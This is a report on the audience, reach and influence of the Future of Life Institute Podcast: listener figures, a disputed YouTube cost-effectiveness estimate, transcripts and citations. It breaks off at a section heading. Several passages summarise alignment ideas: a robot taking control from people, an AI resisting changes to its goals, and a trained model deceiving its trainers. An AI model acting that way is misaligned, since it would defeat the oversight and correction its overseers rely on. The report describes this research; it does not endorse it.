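# Reach and influence of the Future of Life Institute Podcast within AI safety

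## What the podcast is, and how reach differs from influence

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a long-form interview show about the dangers and potential benefits of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit with staff in the United States and Europe, has published it since December 2015. Many of its guests work in AI safety, the research and policy effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. How much the show matters to that field depends on its reach, meaning how large its audience is, and its influence, meaning whether it changes what any of them think or do.

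FLI's stated mission is to steer transformative technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale ...", and it campaigns for that. In 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024*, it worked on the European Union's AI Act, supported SB 1047 (a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed), pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, built a coalition against deepfakes and had a panel of outside experts assess the safety practices of six AI companies. FLI asks the public for donations, and in 2020 it told podcast listeners that contributions like theirs made the conversations possible, according to show notes in Play Podcasts' directory listing, *Future of Life Institute Podcast*. It also gives money away. In 2024 it awarded ten grants of $15,000 for research on AI and the UN's development goals, and a few years earlier it funded a $25 million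 program to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as final).

### Hosts and output

The first episode in the feed, the Future of Life Institute's *Climate interview with Seth Baum*, came out on 22 December 2015 and was about whether the Paris climate agreement counted as a success. According to the dates in the directory Podm8, a second interview followed in January 2016, and no more episodes appeared until late July, when the show became roughly monthly. Dario Amodei was a guest on the 30 August 2016 episode about concrete problems in AI safety, years before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

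Ariel Conn, the main voice of those early years, was on the show by September 2016 and stayed until late 2019, when she finished *Not Cool*, a climate series of 27 episodes in three months. Lucas Perry, who worked on AI and nuclear risk at FLI, started the AI Alignment Podcast in April 2018 and became host of the main show as well. FLI still displays listener reviews that thank him by name. Gus Docker is now host and director, but neither the *Gus Docker* page on the podcast site nor his biography on FLI's main site gives the year he started. By late October 2022 the show had begun a six-month run of Thursday interviews, often with the same guest for two or three weeks in a row, but the notes that Play Podcasts reproduces for those months do not name the regular interviewer. Autumn 2022 is therefore only a reasonable guess for Docker's arrival.

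The AI Alignment Podcast, which people sometimes describe as a separate show, appears to have been part of the FLI Podcast. FLI counts 29 episodes between 2018 and 2020. FLI's main site dates the first to 4 April 2018 and the podcast site to 25 April. The last one found under that name is the Andrew Critch interview of September 2020. A search found no separate feed. Perry opened the first episode by welcoming listeners back to the Future of Life Institute Podcast, and in 2019 his episodes alternated with Conn's in a single feed. Any audience figure for the FLI feed from 2018 to 2020 therefore mixes people who came for alignment theory with people who came for nuclear testing or sea levels.

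By 12 June 2026, Play Podcasts counted 269 episodes and roughly 310 hours of audio, with a median episode length of an hour and five minutes. The busiest year was 2019, with 55 episodes, about half of which were episodes of *Not Cool*. At least ten more episodes have come out since September 2026.

### From alignment papers to AI companions

The first alignment interview gives a good idea of how demanding the series was for listeners. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Perry interviewed Hadfield-Menell, then a fifth-year doctoral student at Berkeley, about his papers. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring people's goals from their behavior, so that a machine can learn what they want without a programmer having to specify it. One of the papers, *The Off-Switch Game*, concerned when a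 robot would let a person turn it off. Hadfield-Menell said that the robot always defers to the person if it is unsure that it has the right objective and believes that the person is perfectly rational. If the model includes a little human irrationality, the guarantee fails, and a robot that has grown confident about what people want may have reason to take control away from them.

Perry stopped to have his guest explain Goodhart's law (once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure), but most of the conversation was like a research seminar. Two years later, Evan Hubinger discussed inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained model pursues the objective used to train it, for over an hour and a half.

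The Future of Life Institute's pages list ten episodes from 23 September to 2 December 2026. Judging by their titles, three are about AI agents and losing control of them, including *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. Two are about psychology, one of them with Sherry Turkle on machines that seek people's attachment. Two introduce short films. The other three cover a possible deal between the United States and China, military targeting, and the commercial race described in *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*. No title mentions a technical method for aligning AI. AI companions, meaning chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, had already come up in interviews in March, May and June. Titles in 2018 gave the topic and the guest, whereas several of the recent ones state an argument.

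This comparison makes the past look somewhat better than it was. The alignment series was only one part of the show, which in 2020 also covered secular Buddhism, nonviolent communication and the eradication of smallpox. Technical guests have also continued to appear. Neel Nanda came on three times in February 2023, mostly to explain mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside neural networks. In January 2026 Nora Ammann talked about formal guarantees for AI systems, and in February the show cross-posted another podcast's interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training program. But the show no longer has a labeled series where a researcher could expect an hour or more on a paper, so a listener who wants that now has to pick through a general program about AI and society.

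Three of the ten autumn guests are founders of FLI: Meia Chita-Tegmark, in *How AI Is Changing Human Psychology (with Meia Chita-Tegmark)*, then Max Tegmark, then Anthony Aguirre. The archive gives little sign that the show is turning inward, since FLI has featured its own people for about as long as it has had a podcast. The three founders reviewed FLI's year together in December 2016, and Chita-Tegmark returned in FLI's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018). On one page of FLI's *Latest episodes*, from around 2021 and 2022, Tegmark or Aguirre is a guest on three of the ten episodes, the same share as in the autumn, though samples of ten are small.

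### Education or advocacy

In its 2024 annual report, FLI lists the podcast under communications, alongside op-eds, press commentary and work with influencers. It calls the podcast a "flagship podcast series" and says it is especially proud of it. The president and executive director add that the show has been reaching new audiences worldwide, but give no figures.

There is a decent case for calling the show education anyway. The interviews are long, and many come with transcripts. A guest gets an hour to set out a view and Docker or Perry gets an hour to probe it, a format poorly suited to slogans. The choice of guests also suggests that FLI wants more than its own message repeated. FLI wrote in a note to *Climate Change with Brian Toon and Kevin Trenberth*, a 2017 interview by Conn, that it chooses guests who will spur discussion and that the interviews do not necessarily represent its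 opinions. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela came on to talk about Anthropic, a company that FLI's panel later assessed.

The case for calling the podcast advocacy rests on the purpose of some episodes. In February 2026 Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group Control AI, argued on the podcast for a global ban on superintelligence, AI that could outsmart and overpower humans. In the episode notes, FLI promised "concrete actions listeners can take" and linked to tools for contacting lawmakers. Control AI was also FLI's partner in the deepfakes campaign. In March FLI released an essay on AI and cancer by Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures program, as an episode of two hours and 43 minutes. Four days later it released an interview about the essay. In May, according to the notes in Podfriend's *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, Aguirre presented his essay series on steering AI away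 from races to replace people.

The 2017 disclaimer does not resolve this, because it covers only what guests say, and an advocate influences an interview show mainly by choosing the guests and the episode titles. The disclaimer also makes little sense when the guest is FLI's president. The podcast is probably best described as an educational program edited by a campaigning organization, with the campaign more apparent in 2026 than when Hadfield-Menell appeared.

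Whether the podcast is labelled education or advocacy affects how to judge its success. Suppose a listener learns from the Miotti episode how a ban would work, thinks it over and decides that a ban is a bad idea. The episode succeeded as education but failed as advocacy. It still influenced the listener, so any measure of influence should include that person.

### Reach, attention and influence

Reach is how many people an episode or a show gets to, whatever they do afterwards. Attention is how long they stay and how closely they follow. Influence is a change in what people believe, study, research or decide that would not have happened without the show. Influence is hard to establish because, for example, a student who applies to a safety program a month after hearing an episode may have started the application before hearing it.

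The figures that platforms and directories publish mostly concern reach, and each has its own way of going wrong:

- A download is one request for an episode's audio file. Podcast apps often fetch new episodes automatically, so the file may never get played, and one person with a phone and a tablet can count twice.
- A follower, or subscriber, is an account signed up to a show or channel on one platform. Someone who follows the show on both Spotify and YouTube is two followers. Someone who lost interest in 2019 and never pressed the button to leave is still one.
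- A view is one counted play of a video, however little of it the person watched.
- The watch-through rate is the average share of a video's length that viewers watch. If people stay for 18 minutes of a 90-minute interview on average, the rate is 20%.

Multiplying views by episode length and watch-through rate gives viewer minutes, the closest of the usual metrics to a measure of attention. Viewer minutes only partly correct for clicks from people who watch very little, and two hypothetical episodes show why.

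Two hypothetical 90-minute episodes show how reach differs from influence. The first reaches 300 AI safety researchers, who watch for 72 minutes on average, and five of them later change what they work on. The second has a better title and gets 100,000 clicks, but the average visitor leaves after 30 seconds. The second episode has more than 300 times as many views and more than twice as many total viewer minutes (50,000 against 21,600). The first is ahead only on average time per viewer, and even that doesn't measure whether anyone changed what they work on.

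Those five cases need checking too. If three of the researchers had already decided to switch and just enjoyed hearing someone agree with them, the episode changed only two people's research projects. That could still be a lot of influence, depending on who the two are and what they switched to.

The second episode might have some value too. A title like *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever* conveys much of the episode's argument before anyone presses play. If one visitor in 20,000 remembered it, read further and ended up working in the field, that would be five people, more than can fairly be attributed to the first episode. The channel's statistics wouldn't reveal this influence, because each of the five would be counted as another visitor who left within a minute.

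Finding people like that requires asking them what changed their minds and what they would have done otherwise, though most people can only guess at the second. FLI did ask its listeners for feedback in 2019, when the notes to several alignment episodes linked to a four-minute survey about the podcast. Play Podcasts preserves those notes.

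## How many people listen and watch

FLI used to publish listening figures for its podcast, and the most recent one found is for 2020. Its 2024 annual report has none. The annual reports for 2021 to 2023 and 2025, or FLI's job advertisements, may include newer figures.

### FLI's own figures, 2017 to 2020

The earliest statement about the podcast's audience is in the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), which reports that tens of thousands of people had listened. The institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) gives a count of 83,000 listens to the 20 episodes that Conn and Perry made in 2018, nearly triple the 2017 figure, which implies roughly 30,000 listens in 2017. If so, the earlier claim would be true only if most people listened to just one episode or if it also covered previous years. More likely, someone mistakenly reported the number of listens as the number of people.

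In the Future of Life Institute's end-of-year episode *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019), Perry said that the podcasts had received over 200,000 listens that year. A year later, in *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021), Perry reported growth of 23% and about 300,000 listens. These figures are consistent if the final count for 2019 was about 244,000. FLI did not explain what it counted as a listen. If it meant downloads, the totals include files that nobody played.

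Much of the growth came from publishing more episodes. Total listens divided by the number of new episodes rose only slightly, from about 4,150 in 2018 to about 4,400 in 2019, when the feed had 55 new episodes. There were fewer new episodes in 2020, so the average was above 5,400, which looks more like real growth in the audience. Perry gave some of the credit to well-known guests, naming Yuval Noah Harari, Sam Harris and Steven Pinker among that year's interviewees. These averages are rough because each year's total includes plays of older episodes.

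These numbers were small by FLI's standards. Tegmark's TED talk on AI, released in June 2018, had 1.2 million views by the following February. FLI estimated that *Slaughterbots*, its seven-minute film about cheap autonomous weapons, had 70 million views across social media.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI December 2018 Newsletter* lists a debate on killer robots and an interview with the astronomer Martin Rees as the main show's most popular episodes that year. For 2019, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI December 2019 Newsletter* (2020) lists an episode on the side effects of climate change and one on applying AI safety and ethics. Even on the AI Alignment Podcast, the most popular episode up to the end of 2019 was Peter Singer on becoming a moral realist (someone who thinks moral claims can be objectively true), followed by an episode on consciousness and then Rohin Shah's overview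 of technical alignment. A good share of the listens from those years therefore went to philosophy, weapons and climate, so the totals overstate how much AI safety research people heard.

### A formula for viewing time

The best public estimate since then covers only YouTube. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to calculate how much useful viewing various channels produced per dollar in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen is from Manifund, a funding platform that has supported AI safety videos. They modeled their approach on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes its cost-effectiveness calculations.

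The formula is a single multiplication:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three factors give viewer minutes. Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. He assumed the share watched was 33%, based on conversations with creators, but used creators' own viewing data where they sent it to him.

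Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, more money or a career still to choose counts for more. Abramovitch expected values to center on 1 to 10, but would assign up to a billion to a video watched only by the US president.

Qf, the fidelity of the message, covers both how much the message matters and how well it comes across. It is measured relative to the average video by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. Someone who values four minutes of an interview as much as one minute of a Miles video should give the interview a Qf of 0.25.

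Qm measures how closely the message matches the values of the person doing the calculation. It ranges from 1, for exactly what they want people to hear, to −1, for the opposite. In Abramovitch's example, a donor who most wants viewers to change careers, and who likes a "pause AI" message half as much, would score a video arguing for a pause at 0.5.

The last step is to divide by cost. Abramovitch counted equipment, editing and people's time, including unpaid time at a market rate, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

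Abramovitch acknowledged that the three quality factors are opinions and invited readers to put in their own. These factors can change the result a lot. He gave the YouTube interviews of Michaël Trazzi, who hosts *The Inside View*, a combined quality score of 0.2. Trazzi applied the same formula to his own work and got 2.7, more than 13 times as much. The first three factors are the useful ones for estimating audience size.

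### Seventeen million views or one million

The study attributed 17 million views and a cost of $500,000 to the FLI podcast. Trazzi objected in the comments that 17 million was the total for FLI's whole YouTube channel. About 12 million of those views came from three films about killer drones and nuclear war. He added up the views for the videos in the podcast playlist and got about 1 million. The remaining 4 million or so would have come from everything else on the channel, such as recordings from FLI's conferences. One of those recordings, a panel on superintelligence, had passed 300,000 views by early 2018.

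The study had ranked Trazzi low, so he had reason to be annoyed with it, but he was right on this point. The study also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, and Abramovitch replied there that he had run his script on the whole channel. He said that FLI had not yet answered his request for data, that its numbers had a wide margin of error, and that the podcast was perhaps the entry that relied most on his estimates.

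By then, a commenter, Michael Dickens, had already used the mistaken figure to re-rank the entries by views per dollar, putting FLI fourth of ten with 35. With 1 million views, FLI gets 2 views per dollar, which would put it ninth if the other entries are right.

The error is smaller when measured in minutes, because the films are short. If all three run for about seven minutes, as *Slaughterbots* does, their 12 million views come to about 28 million viewer minutes at the 33% rate. At the same rate, the podcast's 1 million views come to about 22 million, assuming an average episode of 67 minutes. That average is reasonable, since Play Podcasts' episode count and total running time give a mean of 69 minutes, and its median is 65.

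The 33% figure is harder to defend. Trazzi reported that viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but an average of only 12% of his most viewed podcasts. The result depends heavily on which of the two rates is used.

| Share watched | Time per view | Viewer minutes from 1 million views | Minutes per dollar at $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (the study's assumption) | 22 minutes | 22 million | 44 |
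| 12% (Trazzi's own podcasts) | 8 minutes | 8 million | 16 |

The true figure for FLI could be anywhere in this range, or somewhat outside it. Trazzi's 12% comes from his most popular interviews, and popular videos probably attract more people who click out of curiosity and leave. A less popular FLI episode with a loyal audience might keep its viewers longer. Only FLI can see the real rate in its YouTube statistics.

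For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying YouTube to promote existing videos buys about eight viewer minutes per dollar, excluding production costs. At the lower rate, the podcast gets about twice as many viewer minutes per dollar as advertising, without adjusting for who is watching. This result is much less impressive than the 17 million views suggested.

The cost is no more certain than the watch-through rate. The $500,000 is an estimate, and Trazzi guessed that it represented five years at about $100,000 a year. He asked whether it covered just the podcast or all of FLI's video work, but Abramovitch's reply did not make this clear. FLI's accounts show $2.1 million for education and outreach in 2024 but don't list the podcast separately. If the podcast cost $1 million, the lower estimate would fall to eight minutes per dollar, the same as advertising.

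The study's biggest omission is everyone who listens in a podcast app. Leaving them out understates what FLI gets for its budget, which also pays for the audio. The host of *Cognitive Revolution*, another AI interview show, told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from audio than from YouTube. FLI reported 300,000 listens in 2020 alone, compared with about 1 million YouTube views for the playlist's entire run up to September 2025. These counts may overlap, because FLI did not say whether its listens included YouTube. But if audio stayed anywhere near its 2020 level, the video figures miss at least half of the audience. The 8 to 22 million viewer minutes are therefore best read as an estimate of YouTube viewing only.

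### Objections to viewer minutes

Several readers doubted that viewer minutes were the right measure, even with correct data. Trazzi wrote that a couple of the podcasts in the study had used advertising to raise their view counts, and suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he estimated was 20 to 40 times too low for a video that got its views without advertising. He did not name the podcasts in public, so this is not evidence that FLI bought views.

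Paid views can inflate estimates of viewing time, especially for long interviews, when the share watched is assumed. By Abramovitch's own figures, an advertising view costs about three cents and lasts about 15 seconds. If YouTube counted it as a view of a 67-minute interview, the script would record 22 minutes of viewing, and a dollar of advertising would appear to buy more than 700 viewer minutes instead of about eight.

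Abramovitch answered that advertising is part of a show's costs, so what a channel spends on buying views counts against its score. He added that some people see a video they would otherwise have missed, and that advertisements don't work very well without organic views. Chen thought that perhaps more creators should advertise, provided that they reach equally good audiences. When another commenter doubted that they would, Chen agreed that viewers gained through advertising are less engaged by default. The argument about costs is fair if the costs are known, but FLI's were a guess that may or may not have included advertising. Counting advertising as a cost also doesn't correct estimates of reach, because a bought view that lasts 15 seconds still makes the audience look bigger.

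A second dispute was over length. The formula gives an hour watched by one person the same value as a minute watched by each of 60 people. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long discussion, although the second option produces more viewer minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch was unsure about that choice but fairly confident he would take 5 or 6 million people for an hour over 100 million for two minutes. He accepted that value rises more slowly than watch time, but thought the difference small enough to ignore.

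Dickens thought the difference was large, because a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. He proposed using the logarithm of viewing time, but noted that this requires knowing how long each person watched, which YouTube may not reveal. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a video of a minute or less, and that people often spend one to three years with such material before they change careers. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, added that advertisers and sponsors pay roughly 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than of a long video. Presumably they have found that short clips sell less, though selling a product is easier than persuading someone to change fields.

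This argument matters more for FLI than for most channels because nearly all of its episodes are long. If Abramovitch is right, the podcast's audience has received an amount of exposure comparable to that of *Slaughterbots*, even though it looks tiny by comparison. If Dickens is right, most of those 8 to 22 million minutes added little, especially if the same few thousand people keep coming back. Public view counts can't settle the argument because one person who watches 50 episodes counts as 50 views.

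The most basic objection was that people can watch for hours without doing anything differently. One commenter compared counting viewer minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Trazzi gave the example of Siliconversations, a YouTube channel whose video urging viewers to email their representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. According to Trazzi, a collaboration between Control AI and the much larger channel Rational Animations produced far fewer emails. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about existential risks, said the group surveys people after they have seen an article or video, and that on average 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept their new view.

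Abramovitch did not really dispute this. He wrote that funders want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments, and that viewer minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement. He called the study a first pass and did not want it to cause large shifts in funding. That caution seems right, but a count of minutes is still useful for ruling out extreme claims about an audience's size, such as the one about 17 million views.

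### Followers, ratings and modelled listeners

The remaining indicators are more recent but weaker. The most specific is a mid-May 2026 estimate by CastFox, a podcast directory, that each new episode reaches 4,500 to 23,000 listeners within about 30 days. The estimate comes from a model based on the show's positions in podcast charts, not from a count of listeners.

Two details give reason for caution about CastFox's audience estimates. The monthly reach, 9,000 to 46,000, is exactly double the range for a single episode, so it looks like the same estimate multiplied by two. The listed audience is 22% Swedish, 22% Indian and 22% from New Zealand. An English-language show with as many listeners in New Zealand as in India would be strange, and the even split makes more sense if it reflects the countries where the podcast appeared in a chart.

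The low end of the CastFox range is close to the 4,000 to 5,500 listens per new episode that FLI's own totals imply for 2018 to 2020, so several thousand listeners per episode is a reasonable guess for the audio show today. The high end might also be right because interest in AI has grown so much since 2020, but it would need support from FLI's download statistics.

Follower counts are larger but measure current listening less well. The best source found for YouTube, a mirrored copy of the channel page, showed about 99,000 subscribers in June 2026. The channel also hosts *Slaughterbots* and the other films, so an unknown share of its subscribers came for those. CastFox lists 96,000 followers across platforms but estimates that only 5,000 to 25,000 listen consistently.

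Even fewer people rate the show. An undated page on Podnews, a podcast news site, lists an average of 4.8 from 259 ratings. In a review on Rephonic's *The Future of Life* listing, a social worker in Cairns, Australia, recommends the show to people who are not physicists, philosophers or academics. A more critical reviewer in Canada complained in 2024 about the arguments of two recent guests. These reviews are evidence that the show has some listeners outside research, but they don't show how many.

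| Indicator | Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube subscribers | about 99,000 | June 2026 | Accounts signed up to FLI's channel, films included |
| Followers across platforms | 96,000 | Mid-May 2026 | Accounts that CastFox tracks |
| Listeners per episode | 4,500 to 23,000 | Mid-May 2026 | A model based on chart positions |
| Ratings | 259, averaging 4.8 | Undated | Scores on Apple Podcasts, Spotify and Podcast Addict |

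The first two rows may overlap, so their sum of 195,000 may overstate the audience. CastFox does not specify which platforms it tracks, and if YouTube is one of them, most of the 96,000 could be the same accounts as the 99,000. Adding listeners to followers would be even less reliable, because many listeners are followers already.

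## Transcripts, reading lists and courses

Transcripts make it much easier to use an interview in a paper or a class, because people can search the text, quote it exactly and assign two pages instead of an hour of audio. Listening figures don't capture this kind of use, but it is more likely than listening to leave a written trace. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2018 episode on value alignment, Meia Chita-Tegmark tells of a roboticist at a workshop in Long Beach who wanted the ethicists to just say what to implement. Someone studying how engineers and philosophers came to work together on AI could find that story with a text search, but with only the audio they would have to know already that it was there.

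### Which episodes have transcripts

FLI has two websites for the podcast, and only its main site appears to carry transcripts. All four interviews sampled there from 2018 to 2021 have one: the value alignment episode, Rohin Shah's 2019 overview of alignment research, Toby Ord's interview about his book *The Precipice*, and *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*.

On the podcast's own site, the 2018 episode, listed there as *AI, Ethics And The Value Alignment Problem*, and Shah's overview have only show notes. On the page for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) team's end-of-2019 episode, FLI wrote that the full transcript was below, but there isn't one. FLI probably copied the notes when it built that site and left the transcripts behind. Someone who checks only that site could easily conclude that an early episode has no transcript when it does.

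Newer episodes may not have transcripts. The Future of Life Institute's main-site page for the Aguirre interview of 2 December 2026 has a title, a date, a banner image and links to related episodes, but no transcript or summary. This is thin evidence, because it is a single page, only a few days old, and FLI may add a transcript later. At the end of April 2026, the feed on FLI's podcast site had video, audio, notes and chapter times for that month's interviews but no transcripts, even for an interview that had been out for four weeks. The podcast site also lacks transcripts for the 2018 and 2019 episodes, so their absence there is weak evidence about FLI's current practice. The sample has nothing from 2016 or from 2022 to 2025, so it is unclear when FLI stopped publishing transcripts, or whether it has.

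Chapter times help a little. A teacher could assign just the 11 minutes on forecasting methods in the April interview with the forecaster Peter Wildeford, for example. But FLI was already publishing timestamps alongside the transcripts in 2020. Software can now transcribe an interview in minutes, and the podcast app Metacast offers a transcript of the Future of Life Institute's 2019 overview, so a missing transcript matters less than it did in 2018. The main loss is a public page that search engines can find, other people can link to and the guest can correct.

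### Transcripts on research forums

In 2020 FLI's transcripts also appeared on sites where alignment researchers were already debating each other. An account on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of them publish, posted the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020), an interview with Shah and his fellow researcher Buck Shlegeris. The post is written as if by FLI and includes the transcript. The account was probably Perry's, since a commenter reported emailing corrections to "Luke", most of which ended up in the text. Evan Hubinger's interview from the same year went up on the Alignment Forum, a more specialized sister site. No copy of either interview turned up on the Effective Altruism Forum.

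The discussion under the LessWrong post was as technical as the interview. Both guests had been pessimistic about impact measures, which are meant to prevent damage by penalizing an AI system for changing the world too much. A doctoral student working on them agreed that nobody could explain well how they would scale to very advanced AI, but thought the work was still producing insights into why such systems might seek power.

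Shah then debated Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-founded FLI, about what to measure an AI's impact against. One option is a world in which the AI does nothing. Shah objected that by this standard every driver on the road has a huge impact all the time, because the alternative is a driver who suddenly falls unconscious at the wheel. Krakovna answered that the comparison could instead be with a driver who never left the garage. Shah replied that the roads would be empty in that world, so everyone would constantly feel the impact of not being able to speed down them.

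During the exchange, Shah added a note that Krakovna had convinced him to put less weight on one of his reasons for doubting impact measures. He also corrected the interview, saying that he had mixed up two definitions of power and had not meant to suggest that the world was doing as well as it should on biosecurity.

A researcher changing his mind in public is better evidence of this podcast's influence than most of the other evidence available. However, the change was small, and Krakovna's objection caused it. The interview gave the two of them an occasion to argue, but both already worked on the subject and might have had the same argument anyway.

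Forum readers also improved the transcripts. One reader caught an error that reversed Hubinger's meaning. He had warned listeners not to take an analogy with evolution too far and imagine that everything about it carries over to machine learning, but the transcript split his sentence in two, so that he seemed to say he did imagine this.

### The later history of two interviews

Shah's 2019 overview is a natural episode to give to a newcomer. It grew out of a talk he gave in Puerto Rico at an FLI conference on beneficial AI. FLI released the 77-minute first part, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, on 11 April 2019. The 67-minute second part, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, came out two weeks later.

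Shah described the main research groups, warning that whatever he said about groups other than his own would be somewhat wrong. His group, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), mostly worked on getting AI systems to do what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought that researchers first needed a much better theory of what intelligence is. Some of DeepMind's safety researchers were trying to teach systems the right goals, while others tried to stop them from doing anything catastrophic.

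He also explained ideas so that people outside the field could follow them. To show why an AI might resist having its goals changed, he asked Perry to imagine someone whose only goal was to fetch coffee. That person would refuse an offer to make them want tea instead, because they would then fetch tea and fail by their present standards. The Future of Life Institute's notes to the episode recommend 18 readings.

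The overview was one of the most popular episodes in Perry's series. No results have turned up from the listener survey linked in its notes. A year later FLI invited Shah back with Shlegeris for an update, and in 2021 Perry introduced him as a guest for the fourth time and praised his overviews. No evidence has turned up that anyone outside FLI has cited, assigned or built on the 2019 interview.

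Its age may be one reason, since a map of research groups goes out of date quickly. FLI made a new one after a year. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the groups on Shah's map, closed in 2024.

Searches for FLI's name can also miss mentions of the show. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018), an announcement of an earlier appearance, credited the podcast to the Future of Humanity Institute. If Shah's own research center could mix up the two institutes, so could a lecturer writing a reading list.

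FLI released *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* on 1 July 2020. Perry admitted that the episode was a bit jargony, but told listeners without a background in computer science not to worry, because he didn't have one either. Shah drafted a summary for his weekly research digest, the Alignment Newsletter, and called the episode a great resource for people unfamiliar with its topics.

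By 13 August someone had used the interview to write *Inner Alignment*, an explainer for people who found the original research too long or too technical. It cites two sources, a paper by Hubinger and his colleagues and the FLI podcast. The main example is a program that learns to solve mazes. In all the training mazes, the shortest route goes through a series of red doors and the exit is also a red door, so the program may learn to look for red doors instead of exits. It does very well in training, so the programmer doesn't notice the problem until the program meets a maze where the red doors lead somewhere else.

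More than a dozen later posts link to the explainer, including a guide to two proposals for supervising advanced AI and an overview of the ways AI could go wrong. The voting results from LessWrong's review of its 2020 posts also link to it. People who learned about inner alignment this way may have got something from the podcast without hearing it, and they would not be included in any listening figures.

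It is unclear how much the explainer drew from the interview, because the interview and the paper overlap. For example, Hubinger argued on the podcast that training might produce a deceptive model more easily than one that tries to do what people actually want. A model of the latter kind needs an accurate internal pointer to what people want, and if the pointer is slightly off, the model has no reason to fix it. A deceptive model that discovers it has misunderstood its training goal would correct itself at once, because it needs to perform well during training. The explainer includes this argument but credits it to the paper. The interview may have made the explainer easier to read, or it may have made little difference.

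### Citations and collections of research

The philosopher Iason Gabriel's paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also cites an episode, Perry's September 2018 interview with William MacAskill, with a link to FLI's website. The interview was about moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when it is unclear which moral theory is right. No other paper citing an episode turned up, but there may well be more, since podcasts are hard to search for in reference lists and Gabriel listed this one under Perry's name. He evidently thought the interview worth pointing readers to, but the citation doesn't show whether it changed his argument.

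Researchers might also find the transcripts in collections of alignment texts. Kirchner and colleagues assembled one for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), partly because work scattered across different media was making the field hard for young researchers to enter. No available source confirms that they collected transcripts from FLI's website. However, they analyzed articles from the Alignment Forum in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, and Hubinger's transcript had been on the forum since 2020, so their collection probably includes at least that interview.

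A later version, StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, also draws on selected LessWrong posts and YouTube channels, and its code has a part for audio transcripts. Any of these could have added more FLI episodes, but it isn't clear from the category names which shows they cover. A text's inclusion in the dataset also doesn't mean that anyone has read it.

### Courses, guides and surveys

An onboarding resource is material that newcomers use to learn the basics of a field, whether assigned by a teacher or found on their own. Some of FLI's alignment interviews suited newcomers well. Perry had studied philosophy and often asked the questions an outsider would ask, and FLI gave listeners plenty to read afterwards. Shah's recommendation of the Hubinger episode is also a real endorsement, though a friendly one, since he is a researcher who had been on the show several times.

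There is much less evidence that courses use the podcast. The search for this report found no course, resource guide or university syllabus that names it, but it mostly covered FLI's own pages, forum posts and papers, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. The most likely places to find a mention are the courses of BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI risks, and its earlier AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. The websites AISafety.com and AISafety.info, Krakovna's resource list and the reading lists of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, are also worth checking. It is not yet known whether any of them lists or requires an episode.

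FLI published an interview with Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot on 2 April 2026, but this does not show that BlueDot uses the podcast in its courses. Judging by the chapter times, only about two minutes were about how BlueDot began. Most of the rest covered cyberattacks, jobs, concentrated power and other risks.

If anything, FLI was directing listeners to BlueDot, since the interview's notes link to BlueDot's website. Some listeners may have followed the link and signed up for a course, in which case the podcast would have helped newcomers into the field without appearing on any reading list. BlueDot could find out by asking applicants where they heard about the course.

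Even a listing would show only that students could have used an episode. Suppose a course with 1,000 students offers Shah's overview as an optional extra in a week that already has three hours of required reading. Perhaps 30 students open it and ten finish it. The syllabus would be the same if all 1,000 had listened, or none. A required episode would be stronger evidence, though students skip required work too. Entries on resource lists can also stay up for years after people stop clicking on them.

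Surveys of people who work in AI safety could measure use more closely if they asked about podcasts by name, since an answer of "podcasts" could mean any of a dozen shows. They would also need to separate people who first heard of the field on FLI's podcast from those who started listening after joining the field. No survey results naming the show were found.

Individual stories are weak evidence, but Hubinger told his on the podcast. As a student he read LessWrong and ran his college's effective altruism club. He met people from MIRI at a conference, and they invited him to intern. He doesn't mention podcasts, but the alignment series was new or did not yet exist when he made those choices. Students who entered the field in 2021 could have found three years of interviews online, so their accounts might be different.

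## Comparison with the 80,000 Hours Podcast, AXRP and other shows

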